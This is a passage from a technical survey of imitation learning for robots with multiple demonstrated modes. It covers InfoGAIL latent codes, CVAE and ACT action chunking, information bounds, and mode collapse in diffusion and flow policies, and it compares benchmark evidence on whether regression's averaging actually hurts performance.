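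The number of intentions depends partly on how the costs are written. An engineer can combine any two people's costs into a single cost that takes the person's name as an extra input, without changing any predictions. Either way, a robot needs to predict how each person would rank its options, and demonstrations are weak evidence about options that the person has never had.

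## Imitation policies that carry a hidden mode

A robot that only has to do what people did can skip the cost function and learn a policy directly. To reproduce several modes, the policy needs an input besides the state: a hidden variable z that selects the mode. The probability of action a in state s is then

π(a | s) = ∫ p(z) π(a | s, z) dz,

where the prior, p(z), is a distribution that is easy to sample. In the obstacle example, z could be a coin toss, with heads sending the robot to +1 and tails to −1. Each half of the policy can be an ordinary narrow Gaussian, and the robot never aims for the obstacle.

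Recorded demonstrations aren't labeled with the hidden mode z, so training has to determine what each value of z represents. If the policy learns to ignore z, it is no better at representing several modes than a policy without z.

### Adversarial imitation with a latent code

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier. The classifier's output, D(s, a), is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the policy and not from a demonstrator. The two networks pull the same objective in opposite directions:

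min over π, max over D:  E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₂H(π).

Here E_π averages over the policy's behaviour, E_demo averages over the demonstrations, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. With the best possible classifier, the first two terms measure the difference between the policy's state-action pairs and the demonstrated ones as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

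Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, give the policy a latent code c, which they draw at the start of each run and hold fixed until the end. To make the policy use the code, they reward the mutual information I(c; τ), a measure of how much a trajectory reveals about its code. This is hard to compute, so they train another network, Q, to guess the code from the behaviour, and reward the lower bound

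L_I = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ),

where H(c) is the entropy of the code's prior. The full objective is GAIL's with −λ₁L_I added.

With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or 0.69. If the policy's behavior doesn't depend on the code, Q can do no better than give each code a probability of 1/2, so the average of log Q is −0.69 and the reward is zero. If each code produces a different route, Q can give the correct code a probability of 1, and the reward reaches its maximum of 0.69.

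Li and colleagues tested the method in a racing simulator, on 80 recordings of a person overtaking another car on the left or right. With the information term, the policy passed on the left for one code value and on the right for the other. Without the term, it passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which scores one state-action pair at a time. A policy can score well by visiting most of the demonstrated pairs, even if no single demonstration combines them.

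The guessing network also assigned 81.9% of the demonstrated pairs to the correct side without seeing any labels. Random guessing would score 50%, k-means clustering scored 55.4%, and a conventional image classifier scored 90.8%.

The engineer has to choose the prior over codes before training, and Li and colleagues used equal probabilities. If 80% of people pass on the right, giving each route its own code would send half the robots to the left. The policy could instead use one code for some of the right-hand paths and the other code for the rest, including all the left-hand paths. That would reproduce the 80/20 split and still receive the full reward if Q could distinguish the two sets of paths, but the code would no longer identify the route. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that the reward also discourages actions that suit several codes equally well.

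If a simulator takes over a recorded car partway through its journey and draws the code at random, a cautious driver can become an aggressive one. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called Burn-InfoGAIL that infers the code from the recorded part of the drive.

### Variational autoencoders and action chunks

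A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) derives its codes from the demonstrated actions. An encoder network reads an action together with the state and outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z | a, s). A decoder network then tries to reconstruct the action from the state and a code drawn from q. Training minimises

average reconstruction error + β × average of KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z)).

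During training, the KL term pulls the encoder's output towards the prior, with a strength set by the weight β. At deployment, the robot has no demonstrated action to encode, so it takes z from the prior instead. The decoder can handle this z only if the encoder produced similar ones during training.

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, used a CVAE in Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), now a common way to control pairs of robot arms. ACT uses camera images and joint positions to predict a sequence of future actions, called a chunk. Predicting a whole chunk leaves fewer decision points at which errors can build up. They intended the latent code z to capture the variability of human demonstrations during training, but ACT always sets z to zero, the mean of the prior, when it controls the robot.

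Fixing the code at zero makes ACT deterministic, so it can follow at most one mode from any given observation, whatever the encoder learned. Zero could also lie on the border where the decoder switches from one route to the other, for example if training put the left-hand paths at negative z and the right-hand paths at positive z. ACT usually predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions, so if successive chunks took different routes, the robot would follow a blend of the two.

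If the code carries no information, the decoder can output only one chunk for each observation. ACT's software measures reconstruction error as absolute error, so the best prediction is the median of each number in the chunk, as Kang (2026) points out in *The Latent That Never Was*. These medians can form a sequence that nobody demonstrated. Suppose three people each move sideways once to avoid an obstacle, one at step 1, one at step 2 and one at step 3. At every step, two of the three go straight, so the median path never moves sideways.

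### How much information a code needs

Datres and colleagues calculate how much information z must carry to preserve the modes. They measure information in nats, which use natural logarithms, so a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. Let M be the mode of a demonstrated action and e the probability that the decoder fails to reconstruct an action in that mode. For a state with K modes, and as long as e is no worse than random guessing, their bound is

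I(A; Z | S) ≥ H(M | S) − H_b(e) − e log(K − 1).

The left-hand side is the information the code carries about the action beyond what the state reveals. H(M | S) is the uncertainty about the mode once the state is known. The other two terms allow for errors, with H_b(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). If all K modes are equally likely and the decoder makes no errors, the right-hand side is log K. The code therefore needs 0.69 nats for two modes, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen.

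The KL penalty also sets an upper limit. The average KL term equals I(A; Z | S) plus the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's average output, so it is never smaller than the information itself. The network also has the option of ignoring the code, which makes the KL term zero and leaves some reconstruction error C. The best solution cannot have a higher total loss than this one, so β times the KL term is at most C. Hence

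I(A; Z | S) ≤ C/β.

In a simulated navigation task with two equally common routes, C was 0.459. Recovering the demonstrated route at least 90% of the time requires 0.368 nats, so β must be below 0.459/0.368, or 1.25. In a task with four routes, the same calculation gave a limit of 0.365. Datres and colleagues then trained policies with a range of weights:

| β | Two routes: wrong route recovered | Two routes: success | Four routes: wrong route recovered | Four routes: success |
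|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 77% | 0% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 97% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Keeping β below the limit is necessary to preserve the modes but does not guarantee it. With four routes, the code stopped carrying any information at β = 0.04, about a ninth of the limit. A very small β can also make the policy fail. At β = 0.001 in the two-route task, the encoder and decoder recovered every demonstrated route, but the policy succeeded only 77% of the time, probably because codes drawn from the prior no longer resembled the ones the decoder had learned to use.

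To choose β, Datres and colleagues suggest first training with a small value that preserves the modes, then calculating

β* = (C − reconstruction error) / KL term.

β* is the weight at which the information in the code would add as much to the loss as it removes. To leave a safety margin, they use half of β*, which is 0.125 for two routes and 0.014 for four. Every weight they tested below these values met the 90% target. An engineer can also monitor the KL term during training. If it settles below the required information, the policy will miss the target.

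At ACT's default β of 10, each nat of information in the code adds 10 to the loss. Kang found a typical reconstruction error of about 0.09 in trained ACT models. If C is about 0.09, the code can carry at most 0.009 nats, far less than the 0.69 needed to tell two modes apart. Kang's direct measurements on ACT's own tasks agree with this, as the code did little to improve reconstruction at any nonzero weight tested.

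Zhao and colleagues, however, had reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%. Kang repeated the comparison with the original software and did not find such a drop. Across ten pairs of training runs, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −7.0 to +13.6. The cause of the original result remains unknown. Kang also built a task with a choice that the first observation did not reveal. With a small enough β, the code helped reconstruct the demonstrations on this task. As expected, it did not improve the robot's success, because the robot still received a code of zero.

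### Other ways to train the code

Training can penalise only the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's average output, rather than pulling every code towards the prior. Each code can then identify its mode, but the prior has to cover the codes that the decoder can use. Datres and colleagues compared such policies on four navigation tasks. One produced a valid path 72% of the time with codes from the encoder, but only 57% of the time with codes from the prior. For an ordinary CVAE, the figures were 65% and 61%. A policy that learned to generate suitable codes with a separate network had the highest success rate when using its prior, at 64%.

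A vector-quantised policy uses discrete codes. It replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and the decoder works from that entry. Further codebooks can encode the rounding error that the first one leaves. The training objective is

reconstruction error + β × squared distance between the encoder's output and the chosen entry.

No KL term penalizes the information these codes carry, but training can still leave most codebook entries unused. In Datres and colleagues' tests, this policy had the highest success rate on the two tasks with 16 routes, but in some runs it failed completely on the task with four routes. Their version also draws an entry from each codebook independently when it acts, which can produce combinations that never occurred in training.

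### Turning noise into actions

Diffusion and flow policies use random noise as their hidden variable and do not need an encoder. The noise has as many numbers as an action chunk, and a network gradually turns it into actions.

To train a flow policy, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk a, some Gaussian noise u and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the chunk with the noise:

x = (1 − t)u + ta.

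The network v sees x, t and the state, and predicts the direction from the noise to the action by minimising the average of

‖v(x, t, s) − (a − u)‖².

To act, the robot draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. A diffusion policy mixes the action a and the noise u in different proportions, x = √ᾱ a + √(1 − ᾱ) u, where ᾱ falls as the noise level rises. Its network is trained to predict the noise, with loss ‖u − û(x, t, s)‖². The robot then removes the predicted noise in small steps.

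Squared error normally leads to averaging, and it does so here as well, but mainly in the early steps. In the obstacle example, suppose the groups are equal in size and everyone passes at exactly −1 or +1. Given a partly formed sample x at time t, a flow policy's best guess of the final position is

tanh(tx / (1 − t)²).

For x = 0.5, the network's guess is 0.06 at t = 0.1, 0.76 at t = 0.5 and 1.00 at t = 0.8. The guess starts near the middle of the obstacle. As the noise fades, the sample's position shows which route it is closer to, and the guess moves to that route. All the noise above zero ends up at +1, and all the noise below zero ends up at −1.

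### The limit set by smoothness

The complete map from noise to actions in this example has to jump from −1 to +1 at zero. A neural network is continuous, so it can only change steeply there. Its Lipschitz constant L limits how steep it can be, so moving the noise by a distance d moves the action by at most L × d. If two modes are at least Δ apart, the noise that leads to one must be at least Δ/L away from the noise that leads to the other. The noise in between produces actions that belong to neither mode.

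Datres and colleagues turn this into two bounds. Let N be the number of modes that each receive more than a share h of the probability. Then

N ≤ 1 + ⌊[2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(h)| + 1) / (√(2π) h)] × L/Δ⌋,

where Φ⁻¹(h) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share h of the area to its left, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. In words, a smooth map cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated modes. The other bound concerns B, the probability of producing an action outside every mode:

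L × B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(h)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The more modes a policy covers and the further apart they are, the steeper its map must be to avoid invalid actions.

In the obstacle example, the gaps are 1 unit apart, so Δ = 1. If each gap must receive more than a quarter of the probability, h is 0.25 and φ(Φ⁻¹(h)) is 0.318. The first bound rules out covering both gaps only if L is below about 0.12. The second is more informative, since it implies that at least 3.2% of the robot's paths hit the obstacle when L = 5. The real figure would be higher, because a map that crosses the obstacle at a constant slope of 5 sends 8.0% of paths into it. Keeping collisions to 1% would require a slope of about 40.

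The navigation tests showed this trade-off. Datres and colleagues measured steepness relative to the distance between modes by following straight lines between noise samples that led to different routes. The flow policy's relative steepness was about 8 in the task with two routes and 18 in the task with four, and the policy almost always succeeded in both. In the two tasks with 16 routes, the relative steepness was below 3, and about half the points along the lines produced invalid paths. The policy covered nearly all the routes in these tasks but succeeded less than half the time. The same limits apply to a CVAE's decoder, which also has to turn a continuous code into separate actions.

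### Losing half of a balanced data set

A network that can represent every mode may still not learn to do so. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion policies on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block half a turn away from its target, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, which kept the two directions exactly balanced.

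All ten trained policies nevertheless strongly preferred one direction, using it in 97.6% of runs on average. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied between policies, so the task itself did not favour either one. The chosen pushes worked well, so this is mode collapse rather than averaging.

The problem lay in the trained networks rather than the diffusion process. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal denoising steps directly from the demonstrated actions, the process produced both directions about equally often. Starting from the same 256 noise samples, the ideal process produced actions close to 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained networks covered fewer than three on average. At the noise level where the two directions should separate, the networks responded to changes in the noise only 5.6% as strongly as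 they should have.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to the random pairing of actions with noise during training. Because of this pairing, when the two modes lie close together, nearly identical noisy samples can come from either one. The network has to learn exactly when to switch from predicting the average to predicting a single mode. If its shift toward one mode is too weak, small random variations in training can send nearly all the samples to the same mode.

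Their remedy is to match similar actions and noise within each training batch. If aᵢ are the standardised action chunks and uⱼ the noise samples, the algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing j(i) that minimises

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − uⱼ₍ᵢ₎‖.

In the obstacle example, suppose a batch contains two paths at −1 and two at +1, and the noise samples are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The algorithm can pair the negative noise with the left paths and the positive noise with the right ones, so that from the start the sign of the noise indicates the route. The algorithm needs no mode labels and does not change the network or how the robot samples actions.

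The results for tasks with two modes are below. The score is the success rate, except in Push-T, where it measures how well the block covers the target.

| Task | Rarer mode, random pairing | Rarer mode, matched pairing | Score, random pairing | Score, matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Placing bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
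| Real robot, fruit onto plate | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Real robot, can into bin | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The recovered modes were not always reliable. In a simulated task with four modes, matching restored one that had disappeared, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of its attempts at it. Overall success fell from 87% to 73%. The figures for the real robot come from one training run per task, so they are weaker evidence of how well the remedy works in practice.

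The results also depend on when matching begins. In Push-T, starting at the beginning of training instead of at epoch 50 gave a similar balance between directions but lowered the score to 90.3%. Starting at epoch 100 kept the score high but left 77% of runs in the preferred direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin matching after the policy has learned the basic task but while it still uses every mode.

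### One action per observation

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for lost modes. A continuous recording almost never returns to exactly the same observation, so the training data contain only one action per observation. A sufficiently flexible diffusion network can minimise its loss by memorising that action. Even a balanced data set therefore contains no direct evidence that a demonstrator could have acted differently in the same situation.

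They separate the policy's error into two parts with the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If π_E is the demonstrator's distribution for an observation and P_k is the distribution of the k actions recorded for it, then

W(π, π_E) ≤ W(π, P_k) + W(P_k, π_E).

The first term on the right is small when the policy has memorised its data, so the second term largely determines the error. If we ignore the small spread within each group in the obstacle example, a single recorded action puts all the probability on one side. Half of it has to move 2 units, so the distance is 1. With ten recorded actions, the average distance is 0.25, and with a hundred it is 0.08.

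Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with four modes, keeping the total at 1,000 recorded actions. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy used only one mode per observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost nothing new. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it used all four modes about equally. The advantage of repeating observations disappeared when they increased the data to 100,000 actions, because the policy trained on one action per observation then learned the modes by generalising from similar observations.

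To collect such data, they adapted a method called vine sampling, in which the experimenter picks random moments in a demonstration and asks the demonstrator for k actions from the same state at each one. They tried it in a two-dimensional simulation of a robot unloading boxes from a truck, with a motion planner as the demonstrator and ten actions at each chosen state. In one illustrated state, ten samples from the resulting policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten from a conventionally trained policy all approached the same one.

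The extra variety helped when the robot simulated several candidate actions and carried out the best one. With 10 candidates per decision, the vine-sampling policy unloaded boxes faster and more reliably than the conventional policy did with 100. Adding noise to the conventional policy's input brought its success rate close to that of the vine-sampling policy, but the robot took longer to finish.

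The main drawback is that collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing time. With human demonstrators, the method also requires a simulator that can restore the exact state. A person asked ten times might repeat a favourite choice, and then only recordings from other people would reveal the alternatives.

Memorisation might also have contributed to the collapse in Push-T. Mirroring the demonstrations balanced the data set, but most observations still had only one recorded action. But in Datres and colleagues' navigation tasks, the layout never changed, so the data paired essentially the same image with every route. The diffusion policies in those tasks kept nearly all the modes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chew Chia and colleagues tested the other team's remedy, so it is unclear whether matching the noise would help a policy that has memorised its data.

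A policy that keeps all the modes can have a different problem if it switches between them during a run. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a diffusion policy for driving that could represent conflicting left and right choices but was sometimes inconsistent when it drove through a city without a planned route. The paper proposes adding a branch that predicts a single action during training and removing it before the policy drives. A policy that draws new noise for every chunk may choose left and then right before the car has committed to either, whereas InfoGAIL keeps one code for the whole run. Neither approach determines which way the passenger wants to go.

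### What these policies leave out

None of these methods produces a cost function that an engineer could inspect and use in a new setting. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to derive GAIL from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but GAIL relies on the difference between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrators' instead of an explicit cost. The classifier is a poor substitute for a cost function because it learns to detect how the current policy differs from the demonstrators. If training succeeds completely, the best classifier gives every state-action pair a probability of one half, so it no longer ranks one action above another.

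A diffusion policy contains something closer to a cost. Under the maximum entropy model, the gradient of the log density is the negative of the cost gradient, and a diffusion network estimates this log-density gradient for noisy actions. But the implied cost applies only to situations like those in the recordings, and it does not separate what people wanted from their habits or from the obstacles they had to avoid.

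If somebody closes the gap to the left of the obstacle, where people pass next depends on whether they preferred that side or merely happened to use it. A policy that had learned both modes perfectly would still output only −1 and +1. Its hidden variable selects a route but doesn't encode how much a person would mind taking the other one.

An engineer can still adapt such a policy by sampling many actions and choosing among them with a separate criterion. In the truck experiment, the criterion combined a simulator with a network that estimated future reward, and the experimenters had to define that reward. The search chooses only among actions sampled from the policy, so it is unlikely to consider a mode the policy has lost.

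## How multimodal real demonstrations are, and what averaging costs

The success of diffusion and flow policies, now popular in robotics, is often attributed to their ability to represent several modes, which a network trained on squared error averages. This explanation holds only if the demonstrations contain several modes and the policies benefit from representing them. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2026) tested it on widely used benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising* and found that the policies' advantage did not come from representing several modes.

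### Regression with the same network

Earlier comparisons often gave the diffusion policy a newer network as well as a different training objective. Pan and colleagues compared flow and regression policies that used the same network. To turn a flow policy into a regression policy, they fixed its noise and time inputs at zero and trained it to predict the demonstrated action directly, with squared error. They did this for three network designs and for π₀, a large pretrained robot-control model. The inputs across their 28 benchmarks included exact object positions, camera images, three-dimensional point clouds and written instructions.

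When both used the same network, flow policies outperformed regression policies by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which needed high precision, such as the insertion in Tool-Hang. The two performed similarly on Push-T, which researchers often cite as a multimodal task. The choice of network affected performance far more than the choice between flow and regression.

Pan and colleagues then looked for modes in the trained flow policies. They picked moments where several actions seemed reasonable, such as when the robot in Push-T is on the block's axis of symmetry and could go round either side. From each such moment they drew many actions, and each time the actions formed a single cluster. They also had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions, which would send a robot into the obstacle in the two-gap example. Success rates hardly changed:

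| Action the robot carried out | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action from random noise | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| The action from zero noise | 97% | 99% | 78% |
| The average of 64 actions | 95% | 97% | 76% |

These two tests show that the flow policies succeeded without using several modes, but they do not show how many modes the demonstrations had. The tests examine only the policies, and a policy that had collapsed to one side, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would also produce a single cluster and tolerate averaging.

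In a third test, Pan and colleagues ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, recorded what it did, and trained new policies on those recordings. That policy always does the same thing in the same situation, so its data contain no hidden modes. The new flow policies still did better than regression, with a success rate of 72% compared with 64%. On the original human data the figures were 78% and 58%, so the gap shrank by more than half, from 20 points to 8, though Pan and colleagues describe this as a slight narrowing. Some of the reduction may be due to the absence of modes found in the human data. But the new recordings also lack people's pauses and other inconsistencies, so the test can't separate the two causes.

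### How regression can keep several routes

In the Kitchen benchmark, a simulated arm completes several subtasks, and the demonstrators completed these in various orders. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times and found that the regression policies produced about as many different orders as the flow policies did. A regression policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so this variety must come from differences in the observations.

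High-dimensional observations make this possible because two recordings almost never contain exactly the same observation. In the obstacle example, if each recording also includes the person's exact starting position, someone who started at 0.012 might have gone left while someone who started at 0.015 went right. A flexible network can fit both by switching sharply from left to right between those positions. It then outputs a demonstrated route for most starting positions and averages only in the narrow band where it switches.

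Pan and colleagues measured how sharply each policy's output changed when they moved the robot slightly. The regression policies were more sensitive than the flow policies on every task they tested. On Push-T with exact positions, for example, the sensitivity was 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow. This rules out the idea that flow policies do better because only they can switch quickly between actions.

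Datres and colleagues found the same kind of variety in separate experiments. In BlockPush, a robot arm pushes two blocks to two targets and can start with either block. Their regression policy used the two orders almost equally often, with an entropy of 0.98 bits, where an even split gives 1 bit. Their flow policy ended training with an entropy of zero, which means it used the same order every time.

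### A two-step regression policy

Pan and colleagues separate three ingredients of a flow policy: it learns a distribution of actions, receives added noise during training, and computes its output in several steps, each with its own training target. To find out which of these matter, they built policies with only some of them.

Their minimal iterative policy leaves out the distribution. It uses one network, π(o, x, t), where o is the observation, x is a rough version of the action and t indicates the step. Training minimises the average of

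‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, x, 0.9) − a‖²,  where x = 0.9a + 0.1z,

a is the demonstrated action and z is Gaussian noise. The first term is ordinary regression. The second teaches the network to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. To act, the robot computes a first guess, a₀ = π(o, 0, 0), and then refines it to π(o, 0.9a₀, 0.9). It uses no noise at this stage, so the policy is deterministic.

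This policy did about as well as the flow policies on the benchmarks, with two network evaluations per action instead of nine. When the team fine-tuned π₀ on LIBERO, a collection of tasks with written instructions, average success across four groups of tasks was 92.7% for the two-step policy, 92.5% for flow and 90.6% for regression. Both the noise and the second step were needed to improve on regression, since adding noise to a one-step policy gave no improvement and using two steps without noise did worse.

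The noise matters because the first guess is never exact. Without noise, the second step would train only on perfect copies of the demonstrated action and would never practise correcting errors. Pan and colleagues also found that, after a disturbance, the flow and two-step policies kept closer than regression to the kinds of actions experts took in neighbouring states, even though regression predicted new demonstrations about as accurately. They call this manifold adherence, and acknowledge that no known mechanism explains why regression has less of it.

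The two-step policy cannot represent two modes, but it can avoid averaging them. In the obstacle example, suppose 60% of people pass at exactly +1 and 40% at exactly −1. The first guess is the mean, 0.2, which is inside the obstacle. The second step receives x = 0.18, and the ideal prediction there is

tanh(½ log(0.6/0.4) + 90x) = 1.00.

The policy therefore ends up on the majority's route. The ideal second step stays in the middle only when the groups are almost exactly equal. A trained network may do worse than this ideal, because nearly all its training inputs lie close to 0.9 or −0.9 and it has to extrapolate to 0.18. Still, Pan and colleagues show something similar in Push-T, where a flow policy with few steps sends the robot straight into the block and one with more steps sends it round the side. Part of what they call manifold adherence may be this movement from an average to a real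 route. If so, their results are evidence against the need to represent every mode, but much weaker evidence against the need to avoid averages.

### Counting the modes in a data set

Datres and colleagues estimated directly from the demonstrations how many distinct things people did next in similar states. For a given recorded state, they find similar states in the other demonstrations, using at most one per demonstration, and collect the 10 or 30 actions that follow each one as a chunk. They then compress each chunk to two numbers that capture most of the variation.

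Clustering these chunks directly would be misleading, because people also act differently when their situations differ slightly. The estimator therefore fits a Gaussian mixture to states x and compressed chunks y together, then calculates the distribution of chunks at the chosen state:

p(y | x) = Σ_g w_g(x) N(y; μ_g(x), V_g),  with w_g(x) ∝ π_g N(x; m_g, S_g).

π_g is the share of component g, and m_g and S_g are the mean and covariance of its states. The mean chunk μ_g(x) shifts with the state, so a smooth change in behaviour does not look like a second mode. Two overlapping Gaussians can describe a single mode, so the estimator counts peaks instead of components. It draws 4,096 samples from p(y | x), moves each one up the density to the nearest peak, and keeps the peaks reached by at least 2.5% of the samples.

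On the team's four artificial navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On the robot data they were much lower:

| Data set | Modes, next 10 actions | Modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

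The last data set comes from a task that Datres and colleagues designed to have two modes. A surgical robot has to grasp a piece of artificial bowel without touching a marked spot in the middle, which could stand for a tumour. It can grasp safely on either side of the spot, and they recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. With the longer horizon, the estimated number of modes is near the true value of 2, but a horizon of 10 actions is often too short for the two approaches to separate.

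The estimates also depend on the radius within which two states count as similar. Datres and colleagues tried three radii, and the estimates for the five simulated data sets stayed between 1.00 and 1.23 at every radius and both horizons. The choice of radius or horizon therefore doesn't explain why the estimates are low.

Sparse data might hide some of the routes that demonstrators took. Each artificial task had 1,000 demonstrations in a fixed layout, so every state had many close neighbours. Push-T has 206 demonstrations, with 24 numbers describing each state. If two routes are equally common and a state has only two neighbours, both neighbours took the same route half the time, and no method could then detect the other route. With five neighbours, the chance that all of them took the same route is still 6%. In Kitchen, the smallest radius gave an estimate of exactly 1.000 at both horizons,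 which probably reflects a lack of neighbours more than perfect agreement among the demonstrators.

Averaging over states can also hide a choice. Suppose a task takes 60 steps and people can choose between two routes during the first six. The average number of modes is then 1.1, higher than the Push-T estimate, yet a policy that averages the two routes during those six steps could fail every time. Datres and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or at a few branching points.

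### When averaging is fatal

The same team trained a regression policy and several policies that can represent multiple modes. On all four artificial tasks, regression produced the average path and never succeeded. It also failed all 20 attempts at tissue grasping, each time going to the marked spot that the robot was supposed to avoid. The table gives the results for the other policies. An entropy of 1 bit means the robot used both sides equally, and 0 means it used only one.

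| Policy | Successes out of 20 | Grasps of the forbidden spot | Entropy of sides used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | 1.00 |
| CVAE with learned prior | 17 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Latent code generated by a flow | 16 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Aggregate matching, MMD | 13 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Aggregate matching, Sinkhorn | 17 | 2 | 0 |

The two aggregate-matching policies penalise only the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's average output, which one measures with Sinkhorn and the other with MMD. The Sinkhorn policy collapsed to one side during training but still succeeded in 85% of attempts. The MMD policy used both sides almost equally and succeeded in 65%. With 20 attempts each, chance could explain the difference between these two policies, but not the difference between either one and regression.

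Regression and the Sinkhorn policy both have an entropy of zero, so they would score the same on a measure of variety alone. Regression averaged two safe grasps into a dangerous one that no demonstrator had made, whereas the Sinkhorn policy collapsed to one safe grasp and discarded the other. Collapse is nearly always preferable to averaging if the modes are interchangeable strategies, as they were here. If the choice of side had depended on something the policy couldn't see, such as the position of an unmarked tumour, always using one side could have been as dangerous as aiming for the middle.

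On the simulated benchmarks, the number of modes did not predict how well regression did. The table below gives scores at the end of training. The last column shows the best of the five latent-code policies, picked after the fact, so its scores are biased upward.

| Benchmark | Regression | Flow | Best latent-code policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, exact positions (out of 1) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
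| Kitchen, exact positions (out of 4) | 2.76 | 2.53 | 3.21 |
| BlockPush (out of 2) | 1.99 | 0.47 | 1.92 |
| LIBERO | 93.6% | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Meta-World | 57.7% | 34.1% | 73.5% |

Regression had the best score on BlockPush, which has one of the higher mode counts. On Meta-World, where the count is close to 1, it trailed the best latent-code policy by 16 points but beat the flow policy by 24. Differences in training could explain this pattern, since some policies got worse toward the end. The flow policy, for example, had scored 1.61 on BlockPush at an earlier checkpoint.

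Frequent replanning may protect regression policies from the effects of averaging. If a robot heads for the middle of an obstacle but drifts slightly to one side, its next observation resembles those from demonstrations that passed on that side, and the new prediction moves further that way. Datres and colleagues tested this indirectly by training policies to predict 30 actions at a time on Push-T. When the robot replanned after every five actions, regression scored 0.75 and flow 0.81. When it carried out all 30 before replanning, regression fell to 0.33 and flow to 0.62. In BlockPush, however, regression stayed ahead of flow even with 30 actions, so replanning less often does not always expose an averaging fault.

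### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks with few modes can't show how much modes matter. Pan and colleagues draw conclusions about why particular policies succeed on particular tasks, and they attribute the absence of modes to having few demonstrations relative to the size of the observations. In their artificial example with dense multimodal data, the flow policy learned both modes, while regression gave an output between them. They leave open how common multimodality is when one policy learns many tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave open how common it is in large collections of real-robot data.

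Removing information from the observation can make an easy task multimodal. In *Diffusion-2BC*, a regression policy for simulated driving could follow a route given as input, but without one it could not represent both a left and a right turn at the same junction. On Claw, a benchmark with several valid actions for each observation, the paper's hybrid diffusion policy had 85% lower error than regression and about 10% lower error than an ordinary diffusion policy, so nearly all the gain came from switching from regression to diffusion.

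Overall success rate is also an incomplete measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends judging multimodal policies by success and consistency on each strategy instead of by average trajectory error. By that standard, the Sinkhorn policy in the tissue task succeeds 85% of the time on one side and never on the other.

Losing one of the two sides matters when conditions change. Suppose the gap to the left of the obstacle is closed on 20% of days, and the policy's input doesn't show this. A policy that has collapsed to the left fails on all of those days, while one that picks a side at random fails on half of them, or 10% of all days. Now suppose the robot samples three candidate paths and a separate checker rejects blocked ones before it moves. The random policy then fails only when the left gap is closed and all three candidates go left, which happens on 2.5% of days.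 Sampling more candidates doesn't help the collapsed policy, because they all go left.

Chew Chia and colleagues object that Pan and colleagues did not test uses like this. They note that planning systems that combine learned skills may discover a constraint only when the robot is about to act, and that a skill with only one approach may then be useless. Methods that improve a policy through practice have a similar limitation, because they can reinforce only the better actions among those the policy tries. Theoretical work cited by Chew Chia and colleagues shows that, in some cases, such training can match the demonstrator only if the policy already gives enough probability to the demonstrator's actions.

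These replies do not undermine Pan and colleagues' main finding. When a policy runs once in familiar conditions, one good mode is usually enough, and a better network or a second refining step may help more than extra modes.

### Human drivers and the number of costs

A data set with one mode at nearly every state can still come from people with different cost functions. In the obstacle example, two targets 0.2 apart produced a single peak in the data and still halved the fitted weight. The estimates for Push-T and Meta-World are therefore weak evidence about whether one cost function would be enough.

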